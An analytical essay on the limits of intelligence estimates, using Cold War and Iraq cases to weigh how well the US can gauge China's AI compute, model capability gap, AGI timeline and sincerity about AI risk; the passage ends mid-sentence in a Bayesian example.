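Analysts can know what weapons a rival has and still misjudge what it will do with them. In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships were bringing more and more military supplies to Cuba. In a special estimate on 19 September, the American agencies judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They thought that basing medium-range missiles on the island would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. Analysts counted eight launchers and 16 missiles in western Cuba, and warned in the CIA's *Joint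 Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962) that the missiles had to be considered operational.

This was an error about intentions, specifically about how much risk the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, defended his office's work. His analysts had concluded that Khrushchev would not run such a risk because Moscow had behaved carefully in earlier crises and Americans were angry about Cuba. Kent suspected that Khrushchev had misread the American mood after the Bay of Pigs and the building of the Berlin Wall. He wrote that the crisis had partly vindicated his analysts, because they had correctly anticipated Washington's reaction and the Soviets had misjudged it.

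That was little help to President Kennedy, who had needed to know what Khrushchev would do, including by mistake. Anyone estimating how Xi would respond to an American slowdown has the same difficulty, because they have to know what Xi believes about the United States, including any mistaken beliefs.

After the crisis, the CIA's inspector general reviewed more than a thousand reports and found eight that could relate to the missiles. Kent thought only two or three of these should have made anyone stop and think, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. John McCone, the CIA's director at the time, suspected the truth, but on intuition.

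Kent distinguished between facts that somebody knows and decisions that nobody has made yet. Some Soviet official knew exactly how many Bison bombers his country had. American analysts had to estimate such numbers, and Kent thought their estimates had probably improved over the years, though they had recently raised their count of another bomber, the Bear, by about 15 percent. Nobody could know how many bombers of a new type Moscow would have in five years, perhaps because Soviet leaders had put off deciding. Defence planners can usually cope with a count that is 15 percent too low, but a forecast of whether a rival will put missiles on an island is either right or wrong.

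### Team B

By the mid-1970s some critics thought the agencies were too relaxed about Soviet aims. In 1976 the CIA and a presidential advisory board gave the data behind that year's main estimate of Soviet forces to a group of outsiders known as Team B. The group's purpose, according to a draft CIA memo titled *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, was to see whether the data could reasonably support a more threatening view of Soviet aims, and nobody set up another team to look for a less threatening one.

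In its report *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B accused government analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do. It also complained, in *Recommendations of Team 'B'*, that analysts studied each Soviet weapon separately instead of considering all the weapons together as evidence of Moscow's overall intentions.

But Team B also reasoned in the other direction, from what it thought Moscow wanted to what weapons Moscow must have. American agencies had found no sign that the Soviet navy had a working system for detecting submarines without listening for them. Team B thought the Soviets had tried so hard to develop such a system that its absence was difficult to explain, and suggested they might already have deployed it. Under this reasoning, a lack of evidence for a weapon can't count against its existence.

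According to the online encyclopedia entry *Team B*, the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who could compare Team B's report with later evidence, concluded that virtually all of its criticisms were wrong. Team B had expected a growing Soviet economy to support a rapid military build-up. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the team on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion and spent much of its effort attacking old estimates when it was supposed to produce alternatives to the current one.

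Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and argues that mirror-imaging still distorts American assessments. Team B was right to warn about mirror-imaging, but it mistakenly replaced one assumption about Soviet aims with another, then used the new one to infer which weapons the Soviets had.

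### Israel in 1973 and Iraq in 2002

Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence wrongly inferred Egypt's intentions from its capabilities. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Egypt lacked the aircraft it wanted, so they thought war unlikely even as Egyptian troops gathered along the Suez Canal.

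The Israelis were broadly right that Egypt was too weak to defeat them, but wrong to infer that it wouldn't attack. President Anwar Sadat wanted only to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and force a new round of diplomacy. An analyst could make the same mistake about China by concluding that it has too few chips to beat American laboratories to AGI and therefore won't try anything dangerous. Beijing might have a smaller aim that needs far fewer chips, such as building a model that can break into foreign power grids.

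American agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear judgement. The agencies had little recent evidence, because UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. They knew that Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had hidden a biological programme from inspectors until 1995, and was still obstructing them. Given this record, it seemed reasonable to think he had something to hide.

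After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American search teams found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Saddam seems to have wanted Iran to believe he might still be armed. Analysts were wrong about Iraq's capability, which they had inferred from Saddam's record and from what they assumed he wanted. UN inspectors had gone back in November 2002 and were finding no active weapons programmes, but the invasion began before they could finish.

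### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical parallel to doubts about Beijing's sincerity. Moscow signed an agreement to prevent a shared catastrophe while secretly making it more likely, and hid both its capability and its intentions.

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. By 1972 it had destroyed its stockpiles and converted the facilities. Britain proposed a treaty to ban these weapons everywhere. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Moscow first opposed the idea, then changed its position in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators settled the final text, which left out the British draft's on-site inspections and its ban on research. The two countries signed the treaty in April 1972, and it took effect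 three years later.

At the end of 1971, months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The work eventually spread across 40 to 50 facilities and involved 65,000 people, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Much of it took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and in facilities of the ministries of health and agriculture. Moscow also spent decades falsely accusing the United States of using biological weapons.

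Seven or eight of the factories were built for a major war with the United States. If Soviet leaders expected one, these plants could start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. A foreign analyst who counted every bomb in the stockpile would have missed this capacity. Chinese data centres that run everyday services present a similar problem, because Beijing could order that they be used to train a frontier model.

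American analysts had their first big clue in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak at a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive. Moscow blamed infected meat. In an *Intelligence Assessment* published by the Office of the Historian, most American agencies concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active biological warfare programme at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks, but saw too little evidence that they were still being produced. Washington and Moscow argued about Sverdlovsk until the Soviet Union collapsed.

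Most American agencies were right that Moscow was cheating, at least at this site, but they couldn't prove it or see how large the whole programme was. A missile base is recognisable from above, but a plant that grows anthrax for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The programme's scale became clear after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the laboratories, defected to Britain.

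Even then the programme didn't stop. Between May 1990 and July 1991, senior American and British officials, including President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher, pressed Soviet leaders to close it as many as 15 times, by Leitenberg's count. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly told Bush and Thatcher that it didn't exist, though Politburo documents show he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 under American pressure and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who had run it in their jobs. Russia agreed that September to let outsiders visit its military biological facilities, then dragged out the negotiations until they ended in 1996. Three of those facilities were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote.

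Gorbachev signed the 1987 missile treaty, and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles as promised. An analyst who had called him sincere about arms control would have been right about missiles but wrong about biological weapons. He was also weaker than he looked, because military officials habitually lied to him and the Politburo, and by 1990 he was struggling with food shortages and the break-up of his country. So even a perfectly accurate report on what Xi believes about AI would not establish whether China's army and laboratories tell him everything and do what he says.

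Soviet leaders had their own reasons to doubt American sincerity. After Nixon's announcement, American officials used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The White House and the CIA found out about the deception operation in early 1971, and it had stopped by the middle of the year. Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas suggested that the false stories may have led Moscow to expand its anthrax programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that he had interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and didn't think the operation had affected the decision to violate the treaty.

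Destroying a weapons stockpile is about as costly a signal as a government can send, but Moscow did not respond in kind. It is unclear why. Soviet leaders may have disbelieved the signal, in which case costly signals are less persuasive than bargaining theorists hope, or they may have believed it and seen the other side's restraint as a chance to cheat.

If Washington had known in 1972 that Moscow would cheat, it might have insisted on inspections or spent more on vaccines. Nixon had given up American biological weapons before there was a treaty, so that decision didn't depend on Soviet sincerity. Knowing whether China would cheat on a limit on AI would matter much more, because the United States would be giving up something it wants to keep.

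The case shows that a great power can sign a ban on something that threatens everyone, break it for nearly 20 years, and be found out mainly because of an accident and a defector. It doesn't prove that Beijing would cheat too. Chinese AI models should be easier to learn about than weaponised anthrax, because Chinese companies want customers for their models, while nobody could sell the anthrax. But much AI research needs only a few chips and could be as hard to spot from above as a germ laboratory.

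### What leaders and intelligence services pay attention to

Even a correct estimate of a rival's sincerity might make no difference, because presidents and intelligence services tend to look at different evidence. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany's long-term intentions before the Second World War, and how the US judged the Soviet Union's under Carter and during Reagan's second term, as the Cold War was ending. She read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former officials.

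She compared three explanations of how observers judge a rival's intentions. The first was that they look at changes in the rival's military strength, and the second was that they look at other costly actions, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. The third, her own, was that people notice what they are already inclined to notice, and that this differs between leaders and intelligence services. She checked whether observers' views changed when each explanation predicted, and which evidence they cited for those views. Her explanation fitted best, and the other two had mixed support.

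Intelligence services put most of their effort into counting weapons, because they can track weapons over time. They become experts on weapons, then use that expertise to judge intentions as well. Political intentions did not play a significant role in American estimates of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, according to *The US Intelligence Community's Assessments of Soviet Intentions*. Most of those estimates dealt with Soviet strategic forces and military plans. The same habit may partly explain why ODNI writes so much about China's AI ambitions and nothing in public about whether Beijing fears catastrophe. Analysts may also have had little research to draw on. No coherent body of research on judging intent existed, according to the foreword of *From the Mind to the Feet* (Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna, 2011), a collection of essays on the subject for the US military.

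Leaders rely more on their own theories and on vivid information, especially their impressions of people they have met. They sometimes ignore costly signals. A leader who already distrusts a rival may dismiss a reassuring act as a trick, while a less suspicious one may take it at face value. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler could be relied on to keep his word.

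Suppose analysts tell President Trump there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing would keep a limit on AI when it became inconvenient. He has met Xi several times, including in Beijing in May 2026, and may well trust his own impression more than theirs, whether it is more or less favorable. The fallible source on sincerity in the worked example was worth 4.2 points, but it is worth only about one point if there is a one in four chance that the president will listen.

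Reports on the capability gap could have the same problem, but probably to a lesser degree. A president doesn't form a personal impression of how many chips China has, so analysts have less to compete with.

Yarhi-Milo did not test whether anyone's judgements were correct, so her study can't show that presidents would do better if they listened to their analysts. All three of her cases also involve democracies judging non-democracies, because the non-democracies' archives hold too few records for her to study the reverse. Chinese officials may judge Washington quite differently.

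### Famous failures and quiet successes

In the cases of the missile gap, Team B, Israel and Iraq, analysts who lacked evidence about capabilities guessed at them from intentions, and vice versa. The guesses were plausible, so analysts usually had no sign that anything was wrong. The September 1961 missile forecast was much better because analysts had photographs and no longer had to guess.

Intelligence on intentions can succeed too. *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* (Bick and Potter, 2026) gives the example of Ukraine. In the autumn of 2021 American agencies correctly concluded that Vladimir Putin was preparing a large-scale attack, but only after they had obtained specific intelligence on Moscow's plans. Putin had published a long essay that summer denying that Russians and Ukrainians were separate peoples, which had alarmed analysts but not convinced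 them that he would attack. An invasion requires orders, maps and troop movements that spies can discover, whereas there may be no written record of Xi's willingness to slow down AI.

We can't tell from these six cases how often estimates are wrong. Governments hold inquiries after disasters and historians write books about them, while correct estimates get much less attention. The September 1961 estimate is famous for correcting the number of ICBMs, but few people remember that the same new evidence strongly supported what the agencies had already said about medium-range missiles. The record also leaves out successful cheating, because historians will have counted any country that broke a treaty without being caught as having complied.

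### How AI differs from missiles

State factories built Soviet missiles on state orders, so US intelligence agencies knew whose decisions they had to discover. Bick and Potter point out that private companies, investors and universities now drive much of the progress in AI. A company could still surprise an analyst who understood Xi perfectly, as DeepSeek surprised many Americans with its R1 model in January 2025. But Beijing has strong control over Chinese companies, and could use it to turn their work into a state project.

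American agencies can test the many models that Chinese developers publish, whereas the CIA could not take apart a Soviet missile in 1960. An error as large as the missile gap is therefore less likely for published models. With unpublished models, analysts could easily repeat the mistakes of 1960, either by assuming that Chinese laboratories have built everything they could or by treating Beijing's ambitions as evidence of what is hidden.

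AI is also harder to forecast because it changes faster. Soviet launch sites took about two years to build, which gave the agencies time to find and count them. A new model can appear within months of the last. Bick and Potter add that relative strength becomes harder to judge as the gap between competitors narrows. A two-month error in the estimate would hardly matter if American laboratories were two years ahead, but it would matter a great deal if they were only three months ahead.

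## How well Chinese AI capabilities can be known

Estimates of how many AI chips China has are probably much better than early American estimates of Soviet missiles, because researchers can work from company accounts, criminal indictments and trade data. They can also test many Chinese models, although the results soon go out of date. Forecasts of when China might build AGI are much less reliable.

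### Counting the chips

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria adds up the chips that Chinese companies have bought legally, smuggled in, made in China or rented abroad. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures each chip's peak arithmetic speed relative to an Nvidia H100.

| Source of the chips | Central estimate | 90 percent range | Main source of error |
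|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | China's share of early Nvidia sales |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Smuggling that nobody detected |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | How Chinese chips compare with Nvidia's |
| Rented overseas | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Cloud companies that don't disclose their customers |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Smuggling and rentals |

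A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two compared results only after finishing. This is encouraging, but rough estimates can agree by chance, and ChinaTalk is confident only that its total is right to within an order of magnitude, a much wider margin than the range in the table.

A reader replied with a speech in which a Chinese government official claimed that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. An H100 delivers about two petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and one in 16-bit, so this would be 0.8 million or 1.6 million H100-equivalents, depending on which the official meant. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million.

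Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, thinks smugglers have brought in more. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That figure combines two estimates. For the first, the researchers added up public allegations of missing or diverted chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. For the second, they estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many each one sold, which gave about 700,000.

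Epoch's researchers estimate 23 percent more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but 47 percent more smuggled compute, mostly because they think a larger share of the chips were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwells. Both estimates depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's researchers put the share that journalists and prosecutors have found at between 10 and 80 percent. If the share is 25 percent, the true total is four times what has been found, and if it is 80 percent, the total is 1.25 times.

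A single court case can therefore change the estimate. Zakaria's central estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that trade data were consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia.

Production estimates differ because analysts count different parts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produced 800,000 of them in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they used all their most advanced production lines for them. A die is the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, and most AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory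 to feed it data. China makes very little of this memory, so Huawei couldn't turn that many dies into finished chips.

Huawei's revenue forecast is a rough check on Epoch's figure of 1.5 million chips. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That works out to $8,000 per chip, well below the $20,000 Epoch assumes for the best ones. Most of the others are weaker and presumably cheaper, and Huawei based its forecast on orders it already had, which may partly explain the gap. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat 1.5 million as exact.

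Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's total. Zakaria asked the four main American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. The amount may also have fallen since the Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites late-November reports that data centres in the region had spare capacity, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese laboratories could use distant chips for large training runs. If the report about Zhipu is right, rented chips may have mattered more to model development than ChinaTalk thought.

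Even a perfect count of China's chips wouldn't show exactly what it could do with them. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export rules, has only about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic power. But according to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models because of its high memory bandwidth. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* equates one Nvidia Blackwell chip with about three of Huawei's 910C chips, but adds that Huawei is more competitive at running models than at training them.

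It is fairly safe to conclude that China is far behind in compute, since this holds across the whole range of estimates. At ChinaTalk's upper limit of 4.8 million H100-equivalents, Chinese companies would still have less than a quarter of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. Huawei's 2026 output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's by Epoch's central estimate, and 6 percent at most. But if a new export rule cut Chinese compute by a tenth, outsiders using these methods probably wouldn't notice.

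### How many months behind

Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese AI was about seven months behind American AI (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026). The number came from an Epoch AI article published that January. It was the average gap since 2023, so it didn't measure the gap that April, though Mahmood said the same pattern had continued into early April.

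Other testers get different answers because they compare different models on different tasks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five fields, including software development and cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave leading open-weight models 70 narrow hacking tests, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives estimates from Epoch and from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, for the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch, gives the latest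 figure for hacking ability alone.

| Who measured the gap | Models compared | What they measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Mahmood | Chinese and American | General ability, averaged since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | Five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | General ability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Narrow hacking tasks | 4–7 months |
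| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The British and American governments disagree less than the table suggests. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026. UK AISI placed its hacking ability between that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, which puts V4 roughly five to eight months behind. CAISI found V4 closest to GPT-5 overall and puts the lag at eight months. UK AISI's lowest estimate of the lag comes from a newer Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which performed most like an American model released 4.3 months earlier.

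Four of the six rows compare open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but these comparisons leave out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 4. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

Chinese models tend to trail by more when the test questions are secret. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that they were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be tailoring their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to. If so, a four-month gap on public tests could mean a gap of about eight months in practice.

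Some analysts measure the gap in benchmark scores instead of months. Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on LiveBench while the best American one scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Bloomberg's analyst took this as a sign that the gap was at its narrowest yet. But a laboratory might make up a 3 percent difference in a few weeks, or need a year if the remaining questions are much harder.

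### Kimi K3 in July and September

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one index, soon ranked K3 third in the world. K3 had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

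During those two months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models that overtook K3, though K3 itself didn't become less capable. Artificial Analysis also changed the tests in its index in early September, which may explain part of the fall. If an agency had taken two months to approve a report calling K3 the world's third-best model, that ranking would have been out of date when the report was published.

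The July ranking was also a poor guide to K3's hacking ability. A week after the release, the two governments published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained the most serious level of control, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The testers caution that K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because it comes from this one benchmark.

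But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best American models. For an official who has to protect a small company or a hospital, it may matter more that an open-weight model can do this at all than how many months behind it is.

Every gap also grows between Chinese releases. If a Chinese model is four months behind on the day it comes out, and only American laboratories improve over the next three months, China's best public model is then seven months behind. The next Chinese model might bring the gap back to four months. If this pattern repeated, the measured gap would be a steady four months on release days but seven months just before them.

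Drawing a trend from a few measurements is therefore risky. In July, a technology executive said in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that the gap had fallen from ten months to four and would soon disappear. On Mozilla's figures from 1 September, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by three points on the Artificial Analysis index. By late November, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 18 points, 47 to 65, but Artificial Analysis had changed its method again by then, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap could reach nine months, but this was its own projection.

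Keeping the same tests for years wouldn't solve the problem either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that judging all past models by a single set of benchmarks is a mistake.

### Hidden models and borrowed skills

Public tests miss models that laboratories keep to themselves, in America as well as in China. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi wrote that one could argue GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, but only by counting from public release dates and ignoring Anthropic's stronger Mythos models. If an American laboratory uses its best model privately for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese laboratory releases its best model at once, a four-month gap between public releases is really a seven-month gap. If instead the Chinese laboratory holds its model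 back for three months and the American one releases at once, the real gap is one month.

A different error arises when Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, which may make the developers look more capable than they would be without American help. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. The agencies call this the "critical core" of how the companies develop AI.

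The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, less than seven weeks before K3, so this data could have affected only the last part of K3's training.

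Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, had taken a more cautious view in April in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She agreed that Chinese companies were distilling American models and that this gave them a boost, but she thought it was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. She said distillation can shorten some stages of a laboratory's work but can't copy a whole model.

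The agencies may have secret evidence that Toner hadn't seen. The public evidence shows the amount of copying more clearly than its effect. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. An Anthropic official told Fox News that the gains were "substantial", but the company couldn't say exactly how large.

Mahmood argues that China's steady lag is a sign of copying, since laboratories working independently would be unlikely to stay the same few months behind. The lag is some evidence of copying, but it could also arise because Chinese laboratories read American research papers or have fewer chips.

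How K3 learned matters a great deal for forecasting what Chinese laboratories would do if American companies blocked their access or stopped releasing new models, but not for judging whether K3 can break into a hospital's network. Distillation may also copy some skills better than others. The Decoder suggested it as a possible reason for K3's weak hacking results. American models refuse many hacking requests, so presumably less hacking skill can be copied from them.

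Events since October could help settle how much copying matters. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation that month, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is struggling with similar measures. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, that would suggest they had depended on American outputs. But the November rule cut Chinese developers' access to rented chips at about the same time, which would make the two effects hard to separate.

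### When Chinese laboratories might reach AGI

A forecast of Chinese AGI has to combine chips, algorithms and decisions by Chinese leaders, and the errors in each multiply. As a rough model, suppose that

effective training compute = chips × share used for frontier training × efficiency of the algorithms.

ChinaTalk's highest figure for China's chips is about 2.7 times its lowest. Suppose the share used for training could be from 10 to 40 percent, and estimates of efficiency could differ by a factor of three. The highest estimate of effective compute would then be about 2.7 × 4 × 3 = 32 times the lowest. If China's effective compute tripled every year, that gap would equal just over three years of growth. The figures for share, efficiency and growth are invented, and the errors would often partly cancel out. But an analyst with a fairly good chip count could still misjudge China's progress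 by years.

Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI would need, either. Toner reports that the heads of leading American companies expect AGI within two to five years. If they are right, and Chinese laboratories stay four to ten months behind, China would reach AGI in two years and four months at the earliest and five years and ten months at the latest. Only six months of that three-and-a-half-year range come from uncertainty about the gap. The other three years would remain even with perfect intelligence on China's position, because American laboratories don't know when they will reach AGI themselves.

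Spies inside Chinese laboratories would hear conflicting forecasts too. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie warned that the gap might be widening. In June, after Zhipu released GLM-5.2, Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early the next year, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". Tang's two statements don't necessarily conflict, because matching current American models is easier than overtaking future ones, but a single good release seems to have made him more optimistic.

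Chip forecasts are the most reliable part of an estimate of Chinese AI capabilities, because chip factories take years to build. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China makes that year, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

American policy could make even this forecast wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An analyst forecasting China's chip supply therefore has to predict decisions in Washington as well as in Beijing. The date of Chinese AGI also depends on whether Beijing wants to build it.

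### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and gave both away. It claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests and reported that training V3 had cost $5.6 million. Within days of R1's release, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded app in more than 120 countries. Nvidia briefly lost 17 percent of its value, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index fell 3.1 percent in a day.

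Much about DeepSeek was public before the stock market reacted to its R1 model. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* points out that Chinese media had been running admiring profiles of the company since its founding in 2023, with details of its pursuit of AGI and its large office. SemiAnalysis had published several articles about its abilities. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards buying compute. DeepSeek's V3 model had also been available for weeks by then.

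Some people in the US government and American industry had already noticed DeepSeek. Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024. That year, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's systems, according to Just Security. Even so, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading American AI developers.

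This looks mostly like a failure to notice. A Cipher Brief article infers that intelligence agencies hadn't got beyond initial research or warned policymakers what DeepSeek's work meant. Outsiders can't be sure, because the agencies' reports are secret and officials may have ignored a warning. The article blames a shortage of people working on foreign technology and strict rules on talking to American companies. Those rules may have mattered here, since Microsoft held one of the best clues.

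The clues also look clearer in hindsight. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 language models in China, and many companies have big offices and city subsidies. An analyst who had flagged every such developer would have given officials a list too long to be much of a warning. Testing V3 when it came out would have been more useful and would not have required espionage.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure led some people to think that advanced AI no longer needed much compute. The NSA, CISA and FBI now call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models. Outsiders knew too little about that data to judge the figure properly, so intelligence agencies had something to collect here as well. Outsiders had underestimated DeepSeek before January, and then for a while they overestimated how cheaply it could work. Cloutier and colleagues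 say that nobody ended up using R1 for economically valuable work.

Kimi K3 surprised Silicon Valley eighteen months later, although by then two governments were regularly testing Chinese models. GLM-5.2, released in June, had been a sign that Chinese laboratories were catching up. But outsiders could hardly have tested K3 while Moonshot was still training it. An agency would probably have needed a source inside the company to warn the White House in May.

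## How well Beijing's sincerity can be known

Nobody can test Xi Jinping's beliefs the way outsiders can download and test many Chinese models. American officials have to judge whether Beijing is sincere about catastrophic AI risk from what Chinese leaders say, which institutions they set up and what they sacrifice. An insincere government would do some of the same things, because it would also want credit for caring about safety.

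### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and is not bound by it. In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can make its messages more believable. It can spend resources up front, for instance by mobilising troops, or it can make a public commitment that would be damaging to break.

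Andrew Kydd applied similar ideas to reassurance in a 2005 book on trust between states. He argued that a reassuring act has to involve a sacrifice that a trustworthy government would accept but one planning to take advantage would not. In his account, Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawal from Afghanistan and cuts to the Soviet army helped persuade Western leaders that he wasn't bent on expansion.

Suppose American officials think there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing is sincere, as in the worked example, and Xi then gives a speech about the dangers of AI. A sincere government would give such a speech 90 percent of the time, and an insincere one 80 percent of the time. After the speech, the chance that Beijing is sincere is

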